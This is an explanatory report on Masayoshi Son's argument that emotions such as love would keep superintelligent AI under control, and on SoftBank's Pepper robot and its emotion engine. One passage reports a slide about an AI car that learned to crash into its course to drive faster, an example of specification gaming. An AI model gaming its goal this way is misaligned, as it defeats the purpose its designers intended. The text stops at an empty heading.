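# Masayoshi Son on emotions in robots and superintelligence

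## The 2010 argument that intelligent computers need kindness and love

Masayoshi Son is a Japanese businessman and the founder, chairman and chief executive of SoftBank Group, a technology investment company in Tokyo. SoftBank invested early in the internet and now concentrates on artificial intelligence (AI), telecommunications, robotics and e-commerce. Its subsidiaries include the chip designer Arm. SoftBank has also invested $64.6 billion in OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, for a stake of roughly 13%, according to Singh (2026), in *OpenAI Is SoftBank's Investment, Customer and Collateral. What Could Go Wrong?* SoftBank's results rise and fall with the value of such holdings, which changes a great deal. Kageyama (2026), in *Japanese investor SoftBank Group sinks into losses as company's AI hopes falter*, reported a loss of 1.1 trillion yen (about $7 billion) for the three months to September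 2026, against a profit of 2.5 trillion yen a year earlier.

In *CEO Message*, Son (2026) named "bringing ASI to life" as the challenge of his seventies. ASI is artificial superintelligence, AI far beyond human intelligence. Since 2010, long before he used that name, Son has held the unusual view that such machines should have emotions, above all kindness and love, and that these emotions would keep them under control.

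### Kinds of emotion and empathy

The word "emotion" covers several things in this debate, and it is easy to slide from one to another.

Emotion recognition means inferring a person's emotional state from outward signs such as face, voice or posture. A call-centre program does this when it flags a caller as angry because his voice has risen. The idea predates SoftBank's interest in it. In 1997, MIT News reported on a talk in which Rosalind Picard of the MIT Media Lab said that some computers could already recognise and express emotion. Current systems use facial microexpressions, stress in the voice, variation in heart rate and the wording of messages, according to *The compassion illusion*.

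Emotion generation means computing an internal state, labelled as an emotion, that changes how a machine behaves. For example, a virtual pet on a keyring has a "happiness" number that falls when its owner neglects it. When the number gets low enough, the pet acts sulky.

Felt emotion is emotion that someone consciously experiences, like the dread of a patient waiting for test results. Recognising or generating emotion does not establish that a system feels it. In *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues (2026) found internal representations of emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5, a language model from Anthropic, and concluded that the model has "functional emotions". Goldenberg (2026) points out in a reply, *Do Large Language Models Have Emotions?*, that this claim is about how internal states affect behaviour, not about whether Claude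 feels anything.

Empathy also has two kinds. Cognitive empathy is knowing what another being feels. A salesman who notices that a customer is anxious and uses the anxiety to close the sale has cognitive empathy. Affective empathy is being moved by what another being feels, so that its suffering matters to one's own choices. For example, a woman whose friend is grieving feels some of the grief herself and gives up her evening to sit with him. A common dictionary definition, "the ability to understand and share the feelings of another", combines the two, and *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings* identifies this ambiguity as a particular problem when discussing machines. Some psychologists give the motive to help a separate name, empathic concern, as in *Tool or Companion?* For Son's purposes the sharing and the motive belong together, since a machine that shared people's distress but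 did nothing about it would be no safer than one that didn't share it.

The review *Large Language Models and Empathy* reports that psychopathic individuals typically understand the feelings of others well enough (cognitive empathy) but do not share them (affective empathy), while autistic people often show the reverse pattern. It places the abilities of language models closer to cognitive empathy.

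### From transistors to computers that program themselves

Son presented the "Next 30-Year Vision" in Tokyo on 25 June 2010, after SoftBank's annual shareholders' meeting. The company was then mainly a telecommunications business and was marking its thirtieth anniversary. The talk lasted two hours and used 133 pages of slides. Son looked 300 years ahead in it and called the next 30 only the first step.

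Son began his argument about emotion by saying that the human cerebrum, the large upper part of the brain, has about 30 billion cells, which work like transistors in that each is either on or off. Moore's law is the observation that the number of transistors on a chip doubles roughly every two years. Son calculated that, at this rate, a single chip would have more than 30 billion transistors in 2018. According to SoftBank's official English text of the speech, he added that he had done the same calculation twenty years earlier and got the same answer.

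*SoftBank Next 30-Year Vision* (2010), Son's slides, projects that the number of elements on a chip will grow a millionfold every 30 years, or double every eighteen months. After a century, a chip would have 10<sup>20</sup> times as many elements as the brain has cells, and after three centuries 10<sup>60</sup> times as many. One slide ranks living things on the same scale: an amoeba at 1, an insect at a million, a chimpanzee at 8 billion and a human at 30 billion. The business news site Quartz, which translated parts of the spoken Japanese in 2017, quotes Son as concluding that "in 100 years – compared to just one chip – we'll be less than amebas."

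Intelligence depends on where brain cells are and how they connect, and in a chip also on the program it runs, so comparing the number of transistors with the number of brain cells does not measure it. Elephants have about 251 billion neurons, roughly three times the human total, but nearly all of them are in the cerebellum, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* Estimates for humans also vary. Goriely (2024), in *Eighty-six billion and counting*, puts the whole brain between 61 and 99 billion neurons. Counts for the cerebral cortex in *The uniqueness of the human brain* range from about 7 to 32 billion, so Son's figure of 30 billion is near the top of that range.

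Son's argument depends little on this count or its date. He allowed that the date could slip by several years, and the next step of the argument requires only that machines will some day think better than people.

An ordinary computer calculates only what someone has programmed it to calculate. Son described a different kind of machine, the "brain computer", which would gather its own data and write its own algorithms. He thought the data gathering had already begun, with Yahoo's and Google's search engines collecting data automatically. In 2026 he wrote that the brain computer "is precisely what is now called ASI".

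Son gave more detail to *The Wall Street Journal* that November. SiliconANGLE's account, *Softbank's Son on the Future of Thinking Machines* (2010), describes a machine with sensors for sight, touch, scent and sound, enough memory to store what they pick up, and a "massively parallel relational database" to connect it. Son's example was the fear of snakes, which babies do not have. Children learn to fear death, then learn that a snake bite can kill, and the brain combines the two lessons into a fear of snakes. Son said a machine that could make such connections would eventually have "real emotion and consciousness", and he thought engineers could develop one within 20 to 30 years.

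If a computer writes its own algorithms, its makers no longer decide step by step what it does. The slides illustrate the danger with a car with AI that "learned to crush into the driving course to drive faster", where "crush" evidently means "crash". The slides give no other details, such as who built the car, when, or whether it was real or simulated. Most likely, someone gave the car the goal of going fast, and hitting the course turned out to be quicker than steering round it. Researchers now call this specification gaming, in which a system meets its goal as written but defeats the purpose behind it.

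The slide's position supports that reading. It comes right after a slide that names "symbiosis between humankind and computer" as the biggest theme, and just before a picture of the debate over cloned sheep. The English text doesn't mention the car, but at the same point in it, Son asks whether people should allow something smarter than themselves to exist and whether they will lose control of computers.

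### Love as a means of control

Son starts his answer by dividing the brain's functions into three. He describes knowledge as the brain's data, wisdom as the algorithm that works on the data, and emotion as the brain's goal. In his account, people use knowledge and wisdom as tools to satisfy their desires.

In the speech, "emotion" means something close to motive. A brain computer that collects its own data and writes its own algorithms has the first two functions in Son's scheme but still lacks a motive. Son told his audience that SoftBank wanted computers that make people happy, not, in Quartz's translation, "extra-intelligent computers that mechanically achieve their goals".

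Son thought that only some emotions were good for this purpose, so simply adding emotion would not be enough. He called it dangerous for people to use their brains only to follow their desires or instincts, and he therefore ranked the desires in a pyramid. Physical needs such as eating and sleeping form the base. Sociability comes next, as people with a little more intellect learn not to impinge on others by acting on raw desire. Above that is self-fulfilment, the desire to make one's dreams come true, and love is at the top. (The slide simplifies this to three levels and drops sociability.) The scheme resembles the hierarchy of needs that the American psychologist Abraham Maslow proposed in 1943, but Son put love above self-fulfilment rather than below it.

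Son put love at the top because it controls the levels beneath it. "Love controls our naked, most instinctive desires," the English text reads. He then applied this to machines, saying that "giving a computer a higher level of emotion will actually lead to control." He said a superintelligence with feelings such as kindness and love was the right path for brain computers to take.

Son did not number his steps, and he left one or two of them unspoken. Put in order, the argument is roughly this:

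1. Computers will become far more intelligent than people.
2. They will gather their own knowledge and write their own algorithms, so their makers will no longer direct what they do in detail.
3. What they do will then depend on their goals, and in a brain the goals come from emotion.
4. In people the highest emotion, love, restrains the lower desires.
5. A computer with kindness and love would therefore restrain itself.

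In the speech's conclusion, "control" means the machine's self-control. Engineers usually use the word to mean that a person can correct a machine or switch it off, but the speech includes no control of that kind.

The argument depends mostly on its fourth step, which is a claim about people. Son cited no research for it, and in the English text love is only "thought to be" the highest desire. The fifth step applies the claim to machines by analogy. A computer has no hunger or need for sleep unless someone builds in such desires, so love would have to restrain something else, such as the car's single-minded pursuit of speed. This report considers later whether it could.

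The argument needs at least emotion generation, an internal state that changes the machine's goals. It also needs something that functions like affective empathy, so that harm to people counts against an action. Emotion recognition is not enough, because a car could detect the terror on every face along the road and still have speed as its only goal. It is less clear whether the argument needs felt emotion. Nothing in the five steps requires the computer to experience its kindness, as long as the kindness guides what it does. But Son spoke of "truly high-dimensional feelings" in June and of "real emotion and consciousness" in November, and he never distinguished between acting lovingly and feeling love.

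In the June speech, Son described emotion as something people give to a computer, and they can choose the higher sort. In the November interview, however, he described it as appearing by itself once the machine has connected enough data. If machines come to have emotions that way, nobody chooses which ones they get, and Son's own example of such an emotion was fear.

### The debate Son expected, and loneliness

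Son forecast that within the next 300 years people would face the biggest debate in history, over whether to allow computers to have emotion. He considered this an entirely different level of debate from the one over cloned sheep. The pyramid explains why he expected disagreement, since a computer with desires might have low ones. Son already favoured allowing computers to have emotion. Early coverage left out most of this argument. In a CNN summary of his vision, Goldman (2011) listed "machines that can learn how to love" alongside forecasts of telepathy and a life expectancy of 200 years, but omitted the claim that love would keep the machines under control.

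Besides safety, the appeal of a kind machine had to do with human sadness, the subject with which Son had opened the speech. He had asked on Twitter what the saddest thing in life was and received more than 2,500 replies a day. The death of someone close came first with 21%, followed by loneliness with 14% and despair with 11%. Son nonetheless ranked loneliness first, arguing that death leaves the survivors lonely and that despair also leads to loneliness. The poll is weak evidence because its respondents chose to answer a chief executive on Twitter, and loneliness came first only because Son counted the other two answers as forms of it. The slides include firmer numbers for Japan, where 880,000 elderly people lived alone in 1980 and 4.7 million in 2010, with 8 million projected for 2040.

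Son said SoftBank's purpose was to reduce such sorrow and to increase joy, which for many of those who replied meant loving and being loved. He wanted superintelligent computers to add to people's happiness "just as one person makes another one happy". In the speech he listed practical jobs for robots, such as disaster relief, medical work and housework, and did not propose them as a cure for loneliness. But he did call for a society in which people live alongside "kind and intelligent robots". He described a robot as a brain computer joined to motors, and he wanted SoftBank to make the brain, which he considered the hard part. Four years later the company unveiled Pepper.

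## How Pepper read and generated emotions, and why it failed to sell

SoftBank entered robotics in 2012, when it first invested in Aldebaran Robotics. Bruno Maisonnier had founded the French company in 2005, and it sold Nao, a small humanoid robot, mainly for research and teaching. Maisonnier told Tanabe (2014), in *We Are All Going to Share Moments with Robots in the Future*, that Son had a team searching the world for robot makers. He said his first meeting with Son was planned for 90 minutes but lasted eight hours, and that Son decided that day to invest. By June 2014 SoftBank owned 78.5% of Aldebaran.

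Son unveiled Pepper, a white humanoid robot on wheels, near Tokyo on 5 June 2014. It was 121 centimetres tall and had a touch screen on its chest. SoftBank (2014) set the price at 198,000 yen (about $1,900), planned to start sales in February 2015, and began using Peppers in two of its Tokyo phone shops the next day.

Son traced the project to Astro Boy, the robot hero of a Japanese comic and television cartoon that he had watched as a child. According to Kageyama (2015), in *Softbank's childlike robot with 'heart' set to go on sale*, he told reporters a year later that Astro Boy had no heart and could not understand why people cried, so he made a point of having Pepper appear to weep, with lights welling up in its eyes. Son said that the world already had factory robots, cars and planes, but needed love. Shunji Mitsuyoshi, the University of Tokyo researcher who designed Pepper's emotion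 engine, however, described Astro Boy as "capable of empathy".

SoftBank's launch release called Pepper the first personal robot that reads emotions, and it listed no function for generating them. On stage, however, Son announced "the first personal robot that feels emotion", as quoted in *SoftBank Launches $2K Personal Robot That Feels Emotions, Evolves* (Wagner, 2014). Terranova quotes him describing the work as putting emotion into a robot and "giving him heart". Son therefore conflated recognizing, generating and feeling emotions from the first day, while the Pepper sold in shops could only recognize them.

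### Reading emotions

Pepper's head held four microphones, two cameras and a depth sensor. The software used them to read a person's facial expression, tone of voice and, according to The Japan Times, body language, and then estimated the person's emotion. TechRadar's *You can own the world's first 'emotional' robot* lists the emotions as joy, surprise, anger, doubt and sadness. Mitsuyoshi lists happiness, frustration, anger and sadness in abcjuridic.ro's *INTERVIEW with Shunji Mitsuyoshi from University of Tokyo*. He had worked on recognising emotion from the voice since 1999, and a friend, Kiyoshi Oura, had presented the research to Son.

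After making an estimate, the software chose something for Pepper to do, such as a remark, a gesture or a joke. A company in the Yoshimoto Kogyo comedy group helped to develop the entertainment. In the last stage, memory, each robot would send what it learned about a family's habits and likes to a cloud service, and every other Pepper could use the pooled information. Son said that how much Pepper kept would depend on the strength of the emotion. It would record a child's birthday party "intensely" and compress its record of an evening in front of the television. He later imagined a family replaying decades of such moments at a wedding.

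The early robots fell well short of this. *Emotional robot set for sale in Japan next year* (Kageyama, 2014) describes a reporter's visit to a SoftBank shop on the first day, which included a rough test of the emotion reading. When someone shouted at Pepper, it replied, "You look like an honest person." It also asked questions and moved on to the next topic without waiting for an answer. One visit to one shop doesn't measure accuracy, but SoftBank's launch release gave no accuracy figure for emotions either. SoftBank did tell the press that Pepper understood 70 to 80 percent of spontaneous conversation (Himmer, 2014), but that figure is for words rather than emotions.

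### "Evolved to have emotions"

SoftBank delayed the sale from February to June 2015 to fit a processor four times as fast. SoftBank (2015) also changed its claim, announcing on 18 June that Pepper "has evolved to have emotions", although it still described Pepper in the release's headline as a robot that reads them. The new functions came from cocoro SB (*kokoro* is Japanese for heart or mind), a wholly owned subsidiary that SoftBank had set up on the day of the 2014 launch, with Son as its representative director.

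The design imitates hormones. In the slides for the sales launch, SoftBank (2015) drew it as three boxes. The first holds what the robot has seen, heard and learned, including news, weather and sports results. The second is an "endocrine-type multi-layer neural network", which combines layers of simple computing units with simulated levels of noradrenaline, dopamine and serotonin, chemicals that affect mood in people. The third holds the resulting emotions, such as relief, anxiety, liking and joy.

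A patent application from cocoro SB (Son, Tsutsui and colleagues, 2019) clarifies the middle box. The system uses the sensor signals both to describe the situation and to set the "secretion amounts" of the simulated hormones. The hormone levels then adjust the parameters the system uses to work out an emotion from the situation. If *x* is the situation and *h* the hormone levels, the emotion is *f*(*x*; *θ*(*h*)), where *θ* stands for the adjustable parameters. The hormones therefore act like a mood, so the same compliment could produce joy at one setting of *h* and very little at another.

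The emotions came from Mitsuyoshi's "emotional map", which he named as one of the three parts of the engine. He explains how he made it in his lecture slides, *Emotion measurement 2*. He collected 4,500 Japanese words for states of mind from dictionaries and psychology books, translated them into English, and ended up with 223 groups. He sorted these into four colours: yellow for pleasant emotions, red for hostile and unpleasant ones, blue for anxiety and gloom, and green for calm, the state a healthy person tends to return to. He then arranged the emotions around the chemicals that medical papers associate with them, so that anxiety and relief, for example, lie on either side of serotonin.

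The "223 emotions" are thus a count of emotion words. Mitsuyoshi tabulated more than 30 hormones, brain chemicals and drugs against emotions and bodily reactions, but he left a large share of the cells empty and noted that many of the relations remain unknown. He also writes that the map's outer rings, which attach adjectives and behaviour to the basic states, are subjective, and that uncertainty rises sharply there, as it does in fortune-telling.

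SoftBank's own example of a generated emotion was that Pepper "gets scared when the lights go down". Put together from the release, the patent application and the map, the steps would be roughly these:

1. Someone switches off the lights, and Pepper's cameras register the dark.
2. The software updates its description of the situation and the hormone levels. A fall in simulated serotonin would fit Mitsuyoshi's map, but SoftBank did not say which levels move.
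3. The new levels adjust the network, which now gives more weight to threat than it did a minute ago, and its output is fear.
4. The "heart display" changes colour and movement. Pepper may raise its voice or sigh.
5. A family member whom Pepper recognises comes in. Familiar people are among the inputs that put it "at ease", so the state shifts back towards calm.

SoftBank described the start and end of this process but only outlined the steps between. Its launch documents don't give the size of the network, its training data or the amount by which praise raises dopamine, and they cite no outside test. Mitsuyoshi (2021) described the work in *Pepper no kanjō* ("Pepper's emotions"), published in the journal of the Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence after production had stopped.

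### What Pepper's emotions were about

Son told reporters that Pepper would be cheerful if its household praised it and gave it affection, and lonely and depressed if they ignored it. Owners who pleased Pepper earned points called "cocorogumi", which unlocked special apps. So most of the generated emotions that SoftBank described were reactions to how people treated Pepper. Son also said that Pepper would cheer up sad people, and according to the release, people's facial expressions influenced its emotions. If a sad face made Pepper's own emotional state more negative, and that state made it try to help, that would be a crude version of affective empathy. SoftBank did not say whether the software worked that way or just matched a sad face to a comforting line.

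SoftBank's slides nevertheless presented the result as love. One slide says emotions are necessary "To become family." Another contrasts robots that act when people operate them with a robot that acts autonomously out of love, which is close to the idea of Son's 2010 speech. The map of emotions drawn by Mitsuyoshi, Pepper's designer, supports a more modest claim. He put love in the yellow group with joy, fun, sympathy and pleasure because people in his experiments could not reliably tell the five apart, even in recordings of their own voices. His map also shows love growing out of pleasure, whereas Son's argument needs a love that restrains the lower desires.

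Loving someone in particular also requires treating that person differently from others. In the Keio University thesis *C2AT2 HUB Engine*, Kawanago (2017) compared the robots then on sale and credited Pepper with complex, mixed emotions from its simulated hormones. Pepper's state also changed when it saw a face it remembered. But Kawanago found that Pepper had no attitudes towards individuals, such as fondness or contempt, and so could not treat one person differently from another. Mitsuyoshi described a Pepper that could "like" or "dislike" someone as a goal for the next generation.

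### Does a face reveal a feeling?

Recognising emotions from faces works only if people who feel the same thing make roughly the same face. In 2019 the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and four colleagues reviewed the evidence in *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* and concluded that the link between emotions and facial expressions is too loose to rely on. People smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict. But the way people express an emotion varies with culture, situation and individual, and one expression can accompany several emotions, as when someone scowls in concentration rather than anger.

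In 2021, Juan Durán and José-Miguel Fernández-Dols pooled earlier experiments on six basic emotions and found that the full expression predicted by theory accompanied the emotion about 13% of the time, or about 23% if partial expressions were included. Other research from the same year gives the idea more support. Alan Cowen and colleagues used machine learning to rate six million videos from 144 countries and found that 16 kinds of facial expression occur in similar contexts around the world. However, their study links expressions to contexts rather than to feelings, and people can smile at a wedding without being happy to be there.

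Software can detect a smile, and Maisonnier listed smile detection among the roughly 200 technologies in Pepper. It is harder to infer that a smiling customer is happy, since she may be polite, embarrassed or laughing at the robot. Her voice, her words and the context help to narrow it down, but Pepper was weak at reading context. Kaname Hayashi, who led the development team, wanted the home version to judge whether the person in front of it felt like talking. According to *Meet New Pepper* (Tanabe, 2015), no existing mechanism could pick up the mood of a room in this way, and the team had to start from scratch.

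### Is a hormone level a feeling?

Pepper's simulated serotonin is a state variable, which is a number that a program stores and that affects what the program does next. A thermostat's temperature setting is also a state variable. If an engineer renamed "serotonin" to "register 7", Pepper would behave exactly as before, so the name is not evidence that the robot feels anything. Nor is it evidence against feeling, since one could relabel the parts of a brain too. The sighs and tearful lights are also poor evidence of feeling, because Son's engineers designed them to look like emotion.

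Philosophers disagree about what would show that Pepper has feelings. Functionalists define a mental state by what causes it and how it affects behaviour and other mental states. Fear, for example, seizes an animal's attention, interrupts its plans, stays in its memory and changes what it avoids for weeks. The effects that SoftBank listed for Pepper fill little of that role. They were a raised voice, a sigh, colours on a screen and unspecified changes to its words and actions. Other philosophers think that even the full role could exist without any experience, so they would require more evidence than functionalists do. Neither view gives much reason to think that Pepper has feelings.

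Like Pepper, WAMOEBA-2, a robot that engineers at Waseda University in Tokyo built in the 1990s, used simulated hormones. According to Waseda University's *WAMOEBA Group*, the robot computed a "self-preservation" score from its sensors. The score stayed low while the battery was nearly full and rose sharply as the voltage approached the minimum at which the computer could run. *Emotional Communication between Humans and the Autonomous Robot WAMOEBA-2* (Ogata and Sugano, 2000) reports that the robot calculated four hormone parameters from such scores and used them to adjust its motors, cooling fan and sensor sensitivity. Ogata and Sugano also surveyed 126 visitors to a 1997 robot exhibition about the robot.

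SoftBank's 2015 slides advertised Pepper as the world's first robot with emotions, and Mitsuyoshi's group at the University of Tokyo claims the first "emotion generation" on a communication robot. WAMOEBA-2 weakens both claims, because its hormone-based emotion model had been on public display 18 years earlier. Its variables also had more to do with the robot's own survival than Pepper's did, since a robot stops working when its battery runs out but not when it goes without praise. Some theories of emotion give weight to that difference, though a variable can protect a battery without the robot feeling hungry.

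Pepper's emotion engine hardly mattered to the safety of people near the robot. Son said he had given Pepper a very weak grip so that it would not hurt anyone, and he admitted that it therefore couldn't fetch its owner a beer. Pepper also moved at no more than two kilometres an hour and had sensors to prevent collisions. Its makers made it harmless by keeping it weak, an approach that would not work for a machine far more capable than they were.

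### Why it failed to sell

SoftBank offered 1,000 Peppers on 20 June 2015, and they sold out in a minute. On top of the purchase price, a household paid 14,800 yen a month for the basic plan and, if it wanted insurance, another 9,800 yen, both for 36 months. With insurance, the total was about 1.08 million yen before tax, or nearly $9,000. Son hoped to make the business profitable within five years. The Chinese company Alibaba and the Taiwanese manufacturer Foxconn each agreed to buy 20% of SoftBank's robotics unit.

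A minute's rush for a limited batch is weak evidence of demand over several years. SoftBank planned to sell more than 1,000 Peppers a month from July 2015, which would have come to over 60,000 by the summer of 2020. Foxconn made about 27,000 in all, according to a single unnamed source in Nussey's *SoftBank shrinks robotics business, stops Pepper production*. SoftBank halted assembly in August 2020 after unsold robots piled up, and the public learned of it only in June 2021.

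The emotion engine was partly to blame for Pepper's failure to sell. Hyuga and Alpeyev (2021), in *SoftBank shelves its robot Pepper, touted as the first machine with emotions*, report that it "became a stumbling block" when engineers found Pepper switching between states too rapidly and unnaturally. This is odd because the engine was modelled on hormones, which can take minutes or hours to clear from the body. That is partly why a fright outlasts its cause, and simulated hormones should have smoothed Pepper's moods in the same way. Either their levels changed too fast or something else in the software overrode them. Hyuga and Alpeyev don't say which, and slower settings might have fixed the problem.

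There is more evidence that Pepper was not useful enough. Nussey's three sources blamed its poor sales on limited functionality and unreliability. SoftBank executives recalled that people often asked whether Pepper could vacuum, which it could not. In 2018 the company released Whiz, a floor-cleaning robot. The University of Tokyo was confident in the engine, but Kansai University's laboratory page *感性ロボット* ("affective robots") suggests that people lose interest in robots like Pepper because their behaviour is too mechanical and simple. Better emotion software might have helped with that, but so would better conversation.

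Pepper's lack of usefulness was partly a choice. Hayashi's team had planned many intricate functions but dropped the approach. "We don't demand advanced functionality from our family members or our pets," he said. The recipe app, for instance, suggested dishes in an entertaining way but did not take the cook through the steps. A robot that offers only companionship has to be enjoyable to spend time with, and Pepper could manage only limited small talk. Focusing on emotion therefore hurt sales even where the emotion software worked.

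Hyuga and Alpeyev report that the French engineers also clashed with managers in Tokyo, partly over unwieldy software, and Nussey's sources said the culture clashes harmed the robot's development. These disputes could also have caused the unreliability and the erratic emotions, so nobody outside the company can say how many sales each cause lost. Pepper's failure shows that one awkward, expensive companion robot found too few buyers, but it doesn't settle whether a machine could have emotions that make it kind.

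Aldebaran, the French unit SoftBank had bought for $100 million, lost $38 million in its 2019–20 financial year, according to The Robot Report. It cut its workforce from about 360 to about 180 in 2021 and later passed to a German shareholder. Eurofound, the European Union's agency for research on working conditions, reports that Aldebaran went into liquidation in June 2025 and its last 106 employees lost their jobs.

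## From Pepper to superintelligence, 2015 to 2026

After 2015 Son kept talking about emotion in machines, but his claims varied. Sometimes he predicted that AI will have emotions, sometimes he said it should have them, and sometimes he warned that AI without them is dangerous.

These claims require different evidence, and a person can hold one without the others. Someone might expect machines to develop emotions and dread it, because anger is an emotion too, or might accept the warning but think that nobody knows how to build a kind machine. The prediction and the warning are also in tension, since if every superintelligence is bound to have kind emotions, nobody has to worry about one that lacks them.

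| Date and occasion | What Son said | Claim about emotion |
|---|---|---|
| June 2023, shareholders' meeting | AI should have reason, which his "emotion engine" patents would help to supply | AI should have it |
| June 2024, shareholders' meeting | ASI will have emotion and consciousness | AI will have it |
| October 2024, Riyadh | ASI without regulation could be very dangerous | None |
| June 2025, shareholder letter | ASI needs compassion, is risky without empathy, and will not be "that foolish" | All three |
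| June 2026, shareholder letter | ASI must be guided by wisdom, in harmony with human reason and morality | None directly |
| October 2026, Kyoto | Superintelligence could fall into the wrong hands | None |

### Ten thousand times what?

In talks between 2015 and 2017, Son used IQ to describe how intelligent he expected machines to become. At the Mobile World Congress in Barcelona in February 2017, he predicted that a single chip would have an IQ of 10,000 within 30 years. IQ tests have an average score of 100 and usually a standard deviation of 15, so a score of 10,000 would be about 660 standard deviations above the average. No test could produce such a score, so the figure means little more than that the chip would be far more intelligent than humans.

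Son kept the figure of 10,000 but changed what it measured. In June 2023 he forecast AI with at least 10,000 times the combined wisdom of all humanity within a few decades, according to the Japanese transcript of that year's shareholders' meeting, SoftBank Group's *第43回定時株主総会* (2023). A year later, according to the transcript of the next meeting, *第44回定時株主総会* (2024), he defined ASI as 10,000 times smarter than any single genius, expected it in about ten years, and admitted that he had chosen the number himself. He said a hundred times would do, because people would be outmatched either way. His view about emotion requires only that people be outmatched, so the 10,000, like the transistor count in his 2010 speech, could be badly wrong without affecting the argument.

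### An emotion engine that supplies reason

At the 2023 meeting, Son conceded that the AI in Pepper had been crude. He said the robot could read out prepared lines but could hardly hold a conversation. ChatGPT had changed that. A shareholder who had enjoyed Son's talk of a "superhuman" intelligence asked whether such an intelligence might lead to a war between AI and humanity, as in the *Terminator* films.

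Son accepted that the risk was real and said he favoured regulation. In 2010 he had worried about people losing control of computers, but now he was worried about the people who would control AI. He said that a few percent of people are always bad, and that they will use AI for bad ends if it remains merely a human tool. He therefore argued that AI should be able to regulate itself, and that for this it needs reason (*risei*) as well as intelligence (*chisei*).

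He then said that a fair number of his own inventions concerned "emotion engines". He had been applying for patents on them since Pepper and already held some. He described this work as a way of giving AI reason, although people usually contrast reason with emotion. His description makes more sense in light of the 2010 speech, in which "emotion" meant whatever sets the brain's goals. An emotion engine in that sense would be the part of a machine that determines what is worth doing and what the machine should refuse to do.

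The patents are weak evidence that such a machine is possible, because a patent office checks whether an idea is new and doesn't test whether it makes a machine safe. Son had told the same meeting that he had produced 630 inventions in about eight months and that most of them were probably duds. ChatGPT was a better example. Son pointed out that it would not answer improper questions and described itself as politically neutral. But it behaved that way because OpenAI had trained it to, without anything like Pepper's simulated hormones. The example supports Son's view that an AI can refuse a bad request, but doesn't show that the AI needs an emotion engine to do so.

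### Emotion from more neurons

On 21 June 2024 a shareholder asked Son whether ASI could have aspirations and a vision of its own, and Son said it could. He said people assume that computers cannot have emotion (*kanjō*) or consciousness only because they still look down on computers. In his view emotion is part of intellectual activity. He argued that dogs and cats have emotions, which arise as their neurons connect and disconnect, so an ASI with far more neurons must have them too.

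The argument for this prediction is weak. If dogs have emotions with far fewer neurons than people, the number of neurons does not determine whether an animal has emotions. Dogs and people both have nervous systems that evolved to keep them alive. The units of an artificial network may or may not be enough like neurons to produce emotion, and having more of them is not evidence either way.

Son also cited GPT-4o, which OpenAI had released the month before, and in which he thought something like emotion was beginning to appear. He said Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had recently told him much the same. OpenAI had demonstrated GPT-4o with a voice that could laugh, sing and sound excited, so it would be expected to give an impression of emotion whether or not it had any. The same was true of Pepper's tearful lights. The 2026 research on emotion concepts in Claude Sonnet 4.5 is better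 evidence. It is consistent with emotion generation and so supports part of Son's prediction, but it doesn't bear on his claim about consciousness.

Son told the same meeting that he had been ready to put 1 trillion yen into OpenAI, but that Altman had taken Microsoft's money instead. He counted OpenAI among the deals he had missed, so he was not simply promoting an investment when he made the prediction. He did have another interest in it, because he said his patents would finally prove their worth when machines with emotions arrived.

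Son ended his answer with a claim that bears on safety. He said that as emotion is refined, it rises into aspiration and *jiai* (tender or compassionate love). He used *jiai* rather than the everyday words *yasashisa* (kindness) and *omoiyari* (consideration). His 2010 pyramid also had love at the top, but now the machine reaches it without help. Son gave no reason why it should. People develop lifelong grudges as well as love, and a machine that acquired emotions as a by-product of its size might develop either.

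The next shareholder asked whether ASI could rid the world of war. Son thought so. Many people fear that AI will destroy humanity, he said, but he was more afraid of a few unusual people with nuclear weapons. He said ASI would be far wiser and would use its intelligence to protect people from harm. This time he did not mention emotion. He seemed to expect benevolence to follow from intelligence alone, which is a much bolder claim than the one he made in 2010.

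In the annual letter he signed that same day, *Realizing Artificial Super Intelligence (ASI) for the Evolution of Humanity*, Son (2024) wrote about his grief at losing his father to cancer and his hope that ASI would prevent such deaths, but he did not mention emotion in machines. His letters are therefore an incomplete guide to what he believes.

### The 2025 letter

Son made all three claims together in *It all began with a photo*, his SoftBank Group letter of 27 June 2025. The photo, which he saw in a magazine in 1975 when he was 17, showed a microcomputer chip. He wept because he felt he was watching people begin to create something more intelligent than themselves. He cut the photo out and slept with it under his pillow.

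Most of the letter is about business. Son wanted SoftBank to become the world's leading "ASI platform provider" within ten years, with a position like Google's or Apple's. He expected a few such companies to generate value equal to at least 5% of the world's economic output, perhaps with profit margins approaching 50%. He named Arm and OpenAI as his two "essential engines", committed up to $32.2 billion to OpenAI, and said he was "going all in". SoftBank later reported that it carried out the $30 billion follow-on part of that investment in 2025.

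Near the end, he described the qualities superintelligence should have: "We need intelligence imbued with compassion, kindness, and a sense of humanity." He thought people could neither trust nor respect an AI without these qualities, however capable it was. He also warned that an AI that surpasses people but lacks empathy or care "could pose significant risks", but he did not describe them. Compassion and care go beyond knowing what someone feels, so he must have had in mind something like affective empathy.

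Son then reassured his shareholders: "I do not, however, believe AI is that foolish." He was predicting that superintelligence will have empathy, or at least enough of it to be safe. His reassurance depends entirely on this prediction, which he supported with a single sentence in SoftBank Group's letter, reasoning that people had made and raised AI and that it ought to share the planet with them as a partner.

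By using the word "foolish", Son treats a lack of empathy as a lack of intelligence, although one paragraph earlier he had separated the two. There he wrote that processing power may give an AI "raw intelligence" but that what matters is something deeper. If an AI can be very capable without having compassion, its capability gives no reason to expect compassion.

Superintelligence's human origin doesn't by itself make it kind. People also created and nurtured computer viruses and the atomic bomb, and Son himself said in 2023 that misused superintelligence could have results more frightening than the bomb. His argument can be read more charitably, because language models learn from an enormous amount of human writing and pick up from it how considerate people think and talk. This makes kindness easier to produce in a language model than in a machine built from nothing. But the same writing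 is full of cruelty and deceit. Human origin might give developers good material, but they still have to train models further to bring out the behaviour they want.

The end of the sentence, that AI "should live alongside us", expresses a hope and is not evidence that AI will do so.

Son also did not say how SoftBank would meet the need he had described. He named chip designers, a data-centre project and a system of AI agents for businesses, but no research or product meant to make AI compassionate. That is a strange omission from such a large plan if he meant the warning, though he would have had no need to fund such work if he was sure of the prediction. His heavy investment in ASI also gives him an obvious motive to believe that it will turn out well, but he believed in kind machines long before he invested in OpenAI.

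### The 2026 letter

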